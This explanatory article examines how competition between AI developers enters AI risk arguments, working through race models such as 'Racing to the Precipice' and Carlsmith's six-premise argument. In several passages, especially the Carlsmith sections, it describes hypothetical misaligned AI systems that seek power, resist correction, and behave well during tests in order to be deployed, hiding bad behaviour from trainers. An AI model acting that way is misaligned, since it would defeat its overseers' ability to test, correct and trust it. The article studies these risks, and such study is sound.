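# Competitive deployment as a premise in AI risk arguments and race models

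## Where competition enters arguments about AI risk

Competitive deployment is the premise that rivalry between the organisations building advanced AI leads them to build it faster, test it less or release it sooner than any of them would alone. Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe depend on this premise at some step. Race models also depend on it. These are formal models in which developers trade safety against the chance of being first to build a powerful AI system, such as the "racing to the precipice" model of 2013. In this literature, a developer is a company or team building the most capable AI systems, and the rivalry is mostly commercial. People disagree about whether AI safety writers have examined the premise or merely inherited it. The dispute is hard to settle partly because competition plays different roles in different arguments.

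### From a technical problem to a catastrophe

The underlying worry is about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a careful version of the argument. A system that can plan and has an accurate picture of the world has a reason to acquire money, computing power or influence, because these help with almost any goal. If its goal is the wrong one, the people trying to correct it are obstacles. Unlike the wreckage of a plane, a capable misaligned system might work against the people dealing with the problem. It might also behave well during tests because it has to pass them to be deployed.

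An unsafe technology does large-scale damage when people use it despite the danger or without knowing about it, so the argument for AI risk has to explain why a developer would deploy a misaligned system. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than crash constantly. Similarly, household robots that killed the cat would mostly go unsold. Deployment here means moving a system out of testing into a position of real-world influence, whether by releasing it publicly or by using it inside the company.

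Some explanations of how a dangerous AI system could be released don't involve competition. The developer may misjudge the system, the system may deceive the developer, or the profits may be large enough to tempt a company with no competitors. The system could also escape its test environment without anyone deciding to deploy it. Competition is another explanation, and writers usually use it to argue that waiting, the ordinary response to danger, would fail.

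### Four jobs for competition

One argument is that competition speeds up AI development. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that it might do so "to the extent that society might be unable to install guardrails". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers a mechanism, in which first-mover advantages push research and development spending above the level it would reach without fierce competition. Faster development would leave regulators and outside researchers fewer years to learn, even if no developer were careless and each devoted a constant share of its budget to safety.

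Competition may also reduce safety effort. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one developer announces a breakthrough, its rivals rush out their own releases, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". Unlike the claim about speed, this one assumes that safety work takes time or resources that would otherwise go into capability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, however, predicts that fierce competition will produce considerable safety spending against many types of accident, but neglect of forward-looking research on rare, catastrophic failures. That division is plausible because customers can see when a chatbot invents facts and switch to another, whereas a failure that has never happened does not lose a developer any sales.

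Competition can also tip the decision to deploy. Carlsmith lists "a desire to prevent someone else from deploying a comparable system first" among the considerations that might pull a developer towards release. The developer may have run every test it planned and may dislike the results. But with rivals, it compares releasing its system with a world in which somebody else's version is in use, rather than a world without such a system. If the rival's version is about as dangerous, holding back does little for safety. This reasoning depends on the developer's belief about the rival, which could be mistaken.

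Finally, competition selects which systems and firms survive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, predict that "AIs that adhere to the most constraints will be less competitive", and they make a similar prediction about companies with rigorous safety procedures. Even if cautious developers never cut corners, incautious ones may grow faster and could eventually control the most powerful systems.

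These claims often appear together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a firm that delays a model for additional testing and so risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This example involves safety effort, the timing of deployment and, if the loss lasts, selection. Distinguishing the claims matters because a remedy for one can leave another unaddressed. A law that requires certain tests before public release sets a minimum for safety effort and may delay some deployments, but it does not directly change how much companies spend on developing the next model.

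### Externalities and two games

Competition is easy to confuse with externalities, which can also lead a company to take too much risk. An externality here is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes the general case as effects on people outside a transaction that its price does not capture. Suppose a release would earn a company 10 and cause expected harm of 100, of which the company would bear 5. The company gains 5 by releasing the product whether it has six rivals or none, so even a monopoly can take far too much risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two, listing harm to third parties as one market failure and describing competition as sharpening the choice between speed and safety.

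When developers compete, each one's best choice may depend on what the others do. Game theory describes such situations, and its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it may not be good for anyone.

Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

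| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraint. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better for A in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 3 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to choose to race. Trust does not help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

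Now lower the reward for racing alone from 5 to 3.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt is named after a fable that goes back to Rousseau, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare each. Each player prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and racing if the other races. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect of each other. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to A, restraint while B races is worth 0, and racing is worth 3 whatever B does. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, so A will hold back only if *p* is above three quarters. Trust therefore matters a great deal, as does any way for developers to check what others are doing.

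Changing a single payoff can turn a game in which mutual restraint is never stable into one in which it can be. The claim that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs evidence about their payoffs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the suitably cautious claim that sensible behaviour by each competitor does not guarantee the safest collective result, and adds that liability, coordination, other incentives and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome.

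### Fixed and variable assumptions

Much depends on whether an argument treats the payoffs as fixed or variable. Fixed payoffs are assumed without explanation, while variable payoffs are ones that the argument itself explains or that policy can change.

In January 1992, Sweden began charging large combustion plants 40 kronor for every kilogram they emitted of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain and respiratory disease. Before then, a plant that spent 20 kronor to prevent a kilogram of emissions was 20 kronor worse off than a competitor that did not. Afterwards, it was about 20 kronor better off. An analyst writing in 1991 could have argued that competition keeps plants dirty, and the argument would have been roughly sound as long as polluting cost plants almost nothing, but it would have been a mistake to treat that low cost as an inherent part of competition.

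*Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that after Sweden introduced the charge, average emissions per unit of useful energy fell by 40% in three years and by about half between 1992 and 2007, from 407 to 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour. About a third of the reductions in the first five years cost little or nothing, because operators made them by adjusting the combustion process. The plants still competed, but competition now favoured low emissions. The government returned almost all of the revenue to the plants in proportion to the energy they produced, so plants cleaner than the average made money from the scheme at the expense of dirtier ones.

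The case has limits as a model for AI. Total emissions from the regulated plants stayed roughly flat, because the scheme grew to cover more plants and energy output rose by 77%. The scheme also depended on continuous measurement at every chimney, which accounted for about a fifth of the total cost. No comparable measurement exists for the risk that an AI system poses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even harms that have occurred are hard to trace to particular design choices.

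The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma above if its payoffs are amounts of money. Suppose a government charges each developer a sum *f* for racing. Racing then pays 5 − *f* against a restrained rival and 3 − *f* against a racing one, while the payoffs for restraint stay at 4 and 0. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma if *f* is below 1 and becomes a stag hunt if *f* is between 1 and 3. If *f* is above 3, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A modest charge may therefore not stop the racing by itself but still make it worthwhile for developers to reassure one another.

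### Companies and states

As of late 2026, commentators differ somewhat on which companies are competing. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, dominated the frontier until recently, with Meta and SpaceX (the owner of the Grok models) well behind. He argues that Anthropic and Google are now pulling away because they have better access to capital. A week earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had also called it a two-horse race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic gives most weight to funding and distribution, while Parekh scores the companies on model quality, revenue and valuation. A race model requires similar judgements about how many developers to include and where to put the finishing line. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back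 From the AI Frontier?*, names several candidates for the finishing line, including human-level general intelligence, AI that improves itself, and the top score on various tests. He also thought in August that the frontier looked almost paused, without any formal agreement to slow down.

States compete as well. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%, according to figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic matter. Some definitions combine corporate and state rivalry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts both developers and "state-like actors" under competitive dynamics. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the military and corporate races separately, which makes sense because states and companies stand to lose different things. A company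 that falls behind loses customers and investors and may go out of business. A government that falls behind may believe it would lose a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its leaders might rationally accept a 10% chance of human extinction over a 99% chance of defeat. It is hard to think of a commercial prize that would justify the same gamble to a company's owners, since they would die with everyone else.

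The other difference is who could change the payoffs. A government can impose a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, on the companies within its borders, much as Sweden did with its power stations. No authority can do the same to the United States and China, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accordingly describes races to the bottom as much harder to regulate beyond the borders of a single state. The two rivalries also interact, because a government that expects foreign developers to go unregulated may decline to regulate its own, leaving companies that could have accepted a common rule to compete without one.

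## The 2013 "racing to the precipice" model

In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Racing to the Precipice*, an eight-page paper that models competition to build the first powerful AI. They asked how careful developers would be if each could improve its chance of winning by being less careful. The model has three adjustable numbers and a choice about what the developers know, so readers can trace exactly where the danger comes from.

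### The set-up

The model has *n* developers, which the report calls teams. Each has a capability *c*, a single number that stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI and wins. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety only.

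Subtracting safety from capability in the score represents the safety-performance tradeoff, the assumption that time or resources spent on safety can't go toward speed or capability. In this model, each unit of safety always takes away one unit of capability.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a developer does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The prize is how much more a developer gets by winning than by losing, so it equals *e* when the AI is perfectly safe.

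Each developer's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*. Complete safety offsets exactly 1 unit of capability, so *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with caution. If *µ* is 4, complete safety offsets a quarter of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible developers. If *µ* is 0.1, the strongest possible developer loses to the weakest if its safety level exceeds 0.1 and the weakest takes no precautions.

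### When nobody knows who is ahead

In one case of the model, the developers know *µ* but not anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All the developers face the same problem, so it makes sense to look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. To find *s*, let one developer lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε* while the others keep theirs at *s*.

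The cut changes the result only if the developer would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than *ε*. The probability of this is *ε*/*µ*, however many rivals there are. Winning instead of losing raises the developer's payoff from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, a gain of *es*. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore *ε* × *es*/*µ*.

There is also a cost. With probability 1/*n* the developer would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to succeed by *ε*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium, the benefit and the cost are equal:

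*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

This holds if *µ* is below *en*. If *µ* is *en* or more, cutting corners does not pay even when everyone is completely safe, so *s* = 1 and the risk is zero. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). With *µ* = 1, the results are:

| Developers | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The derivation shows why a larger field is more dangerous. Competitive pressure is how much a developer's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more in winning, with its rivals' choices held fixed. In this version of the model, it equals 1/*µ* regardless of the number of rivals. But adding rivals lowers each developer's chance of winning. A developer with a one-in-five chance is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions than one with an even chance, so it takes fewer precautions.

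As in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium can leave every developer worse off than if all had chosen complete safety. With two developers, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both choose complete safety. But if one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, and they stop cutting only when both reach 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. Neither can then do better alone, since cutting further to 0.4 would yield 0.238 and returning to 0.6 would yield 0.243.

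The developers stop at 0.5 because the gain from winning, *es*, shrinks as safety falls. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a version of this race and suggests that it may drive precautions to the minimum. *Superintelligence 28*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, points out that many such models predict less safety than one would want, but not the minimum. A developer that spends nothing on safety is trying to win a world worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something better. In the 2013 model, precautions disappear entirely only as *µ* approaches zero, when capability hardly affects who wins.

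### When developers know their own capability

Now suppose that each developer knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A weak developer knows that it will probably lose. Making its rare victories more dangerous does it little harm on average, so it is willing to take risks that a strong developer would refuse.

In the equilibrium, stronger developers choose more safety but still have higher scores, so the most capable developer always wins. One with capability *x* wins with probability (*x*/*µ*) to the power *n* − 1. Balancing the benefit and cost of a small cut, as before, gives

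*es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s′*) = *x*,

where *s′* is how fast safety rises with capability. The faster it rises, the closer together the scores are, and the more rivals a small cut overtakes. The solution is *s* = *x*/*K*, where *K* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). Developers with a capability of *K* or more choose complete safety.

To get the overall risk, average 1 − *s* over the possible capabilities of the winner. If *µ* is below *K*, the risk is 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*). If *µ* is *K* or more, it is (*K*/*µ*)ⁿ/(*n* + 1). At *e* = 0.5, an increase in the number of developers can push the risk in either direction:

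| Developers | Risk at *µ* = 2 | Risk at *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 44% | 4.0% |

A developer of any given capability is less careful when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win. The capability at which a developer chooses complete safety, *K*, doubles from 1.5 to 3 when the number of developers grows from two to five. But the winner of a larger race is likely to be more capable, because it is the best of a larger group. With *µ* = 4, the winner's capability is below 1.5 in 14% of races between two developers and in fewer than 1% of races among five.

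At *µ* = 2, nobody in a field of five can reach the threshold of 3, so any winner cuts corners. At *µ* = 4, the winner falls short of complete safety in 24% of races with five developers and 14% of races with two. The shortfall is smaller with five, though, and the average chance of disaster in those races is one in six, compared with one in three with two. This makes the larger field slightly safer overall. The overall risk is the same for both fields at a *µ* of about 3.8. By *µ* = 6, five developers pose about a quarter of the risk of two, although both risks are small.

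Armstrong and colleagues thought that splitting up AI teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to stop the new teams from remembering one another's capabilities. They did not conclude that AI projects should be broken up.

### When everyone's capability is public

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest developers matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second developer has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity *e* of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. At an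 enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

Adding developers tends to narrow the gap between the top two. The average gap is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so with *µ* = 1 it falls from a third to a sixth when the number of developers grows from two to five. At *e* = 1, the risk rises from 67% to 83%.

The formulas in the report give the following risks for two developers under each kind of information:

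| *e* | *µ* | No information | Own capability only | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In the model, risk is always lowest when developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A developer that doesn't know its own capability cannot discover that it is weak and has little to lose, or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues called the danger of such knowledge an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information.

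Making capabilities public usually increases the risk, especially when *µ* is large. If developers know only their own capability, a reckless winner emerges only when every developer is weak, which quickly becomes unlikely as *µ* grows. If capabilities are public, a reckless winner can emerge whenever the top two are close together. At *e* = 1, doubling *µ* from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to a little over half if they are public. The exception in the table is at *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, where capability matters little and the rivals are not very hostile. Public information is safer there because a developer with a clear lead knows that it can be careful and still win.

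### Adding luck

The finding about public information depends on the 2013 model's strong assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that allows for luck. Their players are two states, but the payoffs are the same. If the states' scores differ by *d*, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e ≈ 2.718 here and *m* is what they call decisiveness. At *m* = 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the rule approaches that of the 2013 model. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%.

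Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that states which do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as those that do. They also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more. But public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main simulation, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below *m* = 6 and riskier above it.

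When states know each other's capabilities, those that are close together cut corners on safety, while those that are far apart take more care. As luck plays a larger part, closely matched rivals gain less from each cut, so they quickly become more careful if they can see each other's capabilities. When capabilities are private, a weak state never learns that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks, and luck lets it win more often.

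Whether disclosure is wise therefore depends on the stage of the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, when it is unclear how resources turn into results, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Their evidence comes from historical cases. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up.

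This illustrates well how secrecy can provoke a race, but it is a poor test of the model. The model's states are uncertain about each other, but they all know the true range of possible capabilities, whereas the Americans had been badly wrong. The paper also gives only one case for each combination of information (public or private) and gap (large or small).

Publishing research or code can narrow the gap between developers, while disclosing their capabilities reveals a gap that already exists. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that if everyone has the same algorithms or source code, developers will differ less in capability and the final stages of the race will be closer. It gives the example of a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI system is ready. In a tight race, a developer that spends those months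 on safety may lose the lead to a less careful rival. In the public-information model, a smaller gap also means less safety, unless the lead is still large enough for complete safety.

### What the model holds fixed

Some of the model's assumptions matter more than its formulas. Whoever finishes first wins the only prize, and intermediate products earn no income. Safety work never improves the AI's performance. The model also leaves out customers who refuse to buy unsafe systems, courts that order the winner to pay damages, and regulators that set a minimum level of safety.

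In the example of two developers with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, a regulator could reduce the risk from 50% to 10% by preventing both from choosing a safety level below 0.9. Each would choose exactly 0.9, and each developer's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, so both would have reason to welcome the rule. This assumes that the regulator can measure *s* and enforce the limit, which is much harder in practice than in the model.

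Miles Brundage, a researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the simple race in Bostrom's book would fit reality without changes. He suggested that consumers might reward ethical companies, and that safety and capability might support each other in AI designed to work closely with people. A reader replied that efforts should focus on cases without such incentives. This may be a good reason to study the model, but it isn't evidence that those incentives are absent.

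The developers also choose their safety levels once, at the same time, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can, because they can change their speed at every date. Developers in the 2013 model also cannot stay out of the race. One can choose complete safety and probably lose, but somebody always builds the AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the assumption that developers cannot stay out, but acknowledge its weakness, noting that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

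Fixing the value of disaster at zero also limits how much worse a developer can consider a disaster than a rival's safe success. The difference is 1 − *e*, so a developer with enmity *e* = 1 regards the two as equally bad. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of victory and gives two states the option to pause. A mutual pause can then be stable if the disaster is bad enough.

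The model also understates risk by counting only the winner's precautions, although the AI systems of a developer in second place could also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' precautions affect the outcome and find that risk increases, because each side receives less of the benefit of its own care. If both sides' precautions count equally in the no-information example with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk rises from 50% to 75%, even without luck.

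Finally, competition is the only source of danger in the model. A lone developer would have no rival to beat, so it would lose nothing by being safe and would always choose *s* = 1. The model leaves out externalities and misjudgement, which can lead even a monopoly to take too much risk. It can show how rivalry might reduce safety, but not how much of the total danger comes from rivalry.

### What the authors thought could change

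Armstrong and colleagues treated the number of competitors (*n*) and the enmity between them (*e*) as things people could change, whereas arguments that treat a race as inevitable often take both as given. They proposed encouraging groups to merge, which would reduce *n*. To reduce *e*, they suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies, forming joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Better relations might also let the groups agree to abandon the equilibrium altogether. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model and shows that a commitment to share the winnings has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

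"Racing to the precipice" offers less hope of changing *µ*, which depends mostly on the technology, though it suggests directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. It also notes that its remedies could conflict, because keeping capabilities secret may reduce danger in some races but makes trust harder to build.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in the model, but can still leave it high. When developers know only their own capability, with two developers and *µ* = 1, the risk is 67% at *e* = 1 and 56% at *e* = 0.5, and it stays above 33% for any enmity greater than zero. Even developers that barely mind losing have a reason to cut corners, because a careful developer may lose to a weaker rival that takes fewer precautions. Besides trust, developers would need some way to agree on safety levels or check them.

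The model therefore does not support the claim that a race to disaster is unavoidable. With two developers, *µ* = 1 and no information about capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero. The report does not estimate *µ* or *e* for any real developer, so its percentages are not forecasts. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), the journal version, says in its abstract that the results point to ways of making AI safer "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to the model a similarly modest result, that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

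## The argument that misaligned systems will be deployed anyway

Carlsmith strengthens his own objection about planes before he answers it. Just as people would not fly in planes that kept crashing, they should avoid unsafe AI, and be more cautious as the stakes grow. A developer whose system causes serious harm can expect a public backlash, tighter regulation and lost business, as Boeing found after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. People who release a system that could kill everyone also risk their own lives and their families'. He expects self-driving cars to be very safe, and possibly safer than they need to be, by the time they are common.

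In the 2013 race model, competition is the only reason to take a risk. Carlsmith gives several reasons a developer might deploy a misaligned system despite these deterrents, so a reader can remove competition from his argument and see how much of it still holds.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns the period up to 2070 and has six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works in the real world.
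2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, which he puts at more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power to AI.
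6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability that all six of his premises hold at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. None of the premises mentions competition, but he gives it as one reason to expect that developers will deploy the systems described in the third.

Carlsmith also uses that premise to answer the objection about planes. The robot that kills the cat is never deployed, but the system that worries him does what people want during testing. It seeks power only in circumstances that the tests did not cover or that it recognised as different from a test.

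In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) treats these premises as a leading version of the argument but disputes a different part of it. He accepts that training may leave AI systems with somewhat faulty goals, but doubts that the faults would be bad enough for a system to disempower humanity, partly because language models already understand why many harmful ways of following an instruction are wrong. If he is right, competition matters much less, because the systems that developers rushed out would have only ordinary defects.

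### How a developer decides

Carlsmith imagines decision-makers at a company or in a government who have built a system that is in fact misaligned. They can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on what they believe about the system and on the benefits and drawbacks they weigh.

Decision-makers may be wrong about how a system will behave. They may have put too little effort into testing or lacked good tools for it, and the system may face conditions in use that were absent in the laboratory. Carlsmith's list of the benefits of deployment includes profit, power, prestige, the chance to solve social problems and the thrill of discovery. Only two items on the list involve rivals, namely the need to keep up with a competitor and the wish to deploy before somebody else does. The reasons against deployment are the risk that an unreliable product will fail, the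 legal and reputational consequences of an accident, the danger to the decision-makers and their concern for other people. A misaligned system may still bring many of the benefits, at least for a while, because it can earn money or cure diseases before it does anything wrong.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a rival changes the decision. Suppose a developer gains 10 by deploying, a disaster would cost it 1,000 whoever caused it, and it believes that its system will cause a disaster with probability *p*. Without a rival, deploying is worth 10 − 1,000*p* and holding back is worth nothing, so it deploys if *p* is below 1%. Now suppose that, whatever the developer does, a rival will deploy a system with the same flaw with probability *q*. Holding back no longer guarantees safety, and its expected cost is 1,000*pq*. The developer deploys if

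10 − 1,000*p* > −1,000*pq*, which simplifies to *p* < 0.01/(1 − *q*).

If a developer thinks its rival has a 50% chance of deploying, it accepts a risk of disaster of up to 2%. If it puts that chance at 90%, it accepts up to 10%. Its gain from deploying and its fear of disaster are the same in both cases, but it has less power to prevent a disaster when the rival is more likely to deploy.

This depends on the two systems sharing a flaw. If they failed independently, the developer's own release would add almost as much danger as it would without a rival, and the threshold would stay barely above 1% even at *q* = 0.9. "Someone else will do it anyway" would then be a much weaker excuse. Shared flaws are plausible, since companies train their systems in similar ways, and Carlsmith notes that the difficulty of making a system safe may be similar for everyone. But people who use the excuse seldom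 defend this assumption about the technology.

The excuse also applies only to losses that the developer would suffer no matter who caused the disaster. Legal damages and loss of reputation fall mainly on the developer whose system failed, so the existence of a reckless rival does not reduce them.

### Four risk factors

Carlsmith treats externalities and competition together as one of four factors he singles out as making a bad decision more likely. He compares the externality to climate change, in which polluters bear little of the harm they cause, though he acknowledges that AI developers would have more to fear for themselves. But each deployment might add only slightly to the total risk, and many slight risks can accumulate. Competition could make matters worse in a loop. A developer that would have spent more time on safety if its position were secure takes a risk to keep up, its rivals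 do the same, and it then has to choose between taking a greater risk and dropping out.

Carlsmith concedes that pharmaceutical companies also gain from being first, yet we do not see a race to the bottom on safety there, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have "raised the 'bottom' sufficiently high". A drug company can't catch up with a rival by skipping clinical trials if regulators won't let it sell an untested drug. He distinguishes abstract game theory from "the concrete mess of social and political reality" and leaves open how strong competition in AI will be.

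Given this concession, competition alone does not explain unsafe deployment. The argument must also claim that markets, courts and regulators will not do for AI what they seem to have done for medicines. Carlsmith gives some support for this claim, pointing out that these mechanisms have not dealt adequately with climate change and that misaligned AI could do extreme harm to outsiders. The possibility of deception is a stronger reason to doubt that they will work for AI. Clinical trials are informative partly because a drug cannot detect the trial and act differently during it, as a deceptive AI system might when tested.

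Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argue that cutting corners is often competitive, even in regulated industries. Their examples, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, are Volkswagen and Boeing, which are both still very large companies. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's management knew about and downplayed flaws in the flight control system behind the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

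Both sides can cite the Boeing case, as evidence that failure is expensive or that companies survive it. It shows that companies can make reckless decisions even in an industry with high minimum safety standards. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash and Boeing had to fix it, so the danger did not keep growing. Industries with good safety records have usually had accidents to learn from. For AI, the important question is whether the early accidents will be small enough for developers and regulators to learn from them too.

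Carlsmith's second factor is the number of actors. As more organisations become able to build powerful systems, it becomes more likely that at least one is overconfident, greedy or beyond the reach of the law. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is about 40%, even if none of them is racing.

The next factor, which he calls bottlenecks on usefulness, is that people have little reason to deploy a useless product but are tempted to deploy a useful one. He asks the reader to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about people and would seize power if it got them more of what they like. At first the scientists keep them confined. Then a pandemic begins, and the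 chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith thinks that somebody would give in and use the chimpanzees, and that people who refused would lose elections and fall behind their business and military rivals.

Deception makes such temptations harder to judge, because a misaligned system may deliberately pass its tests. Developers will probably catch clumsy attempts at deception in early systems, but Carlsmith doubts these warnings will be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its trainers can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting which bad behaviour people will notice, so a fall in bad behaviour might mean the problem has gone away or the systems have learned to hide it. Even a recognised danger can go unsolved for a long time. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate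 change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

### The argument without competition

A single developer with no reason to expect a rival could still misjudge its system. If the true chance of disaster is 20% but its tests suggest 0.5%, the developer in the calculation above will deploy even without competition. Unlike a developer in a race, it can test for another year without falling behind. More testing would help with honest mistakes, but it would help much less with a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, so deception is the factor that depends least on competition.

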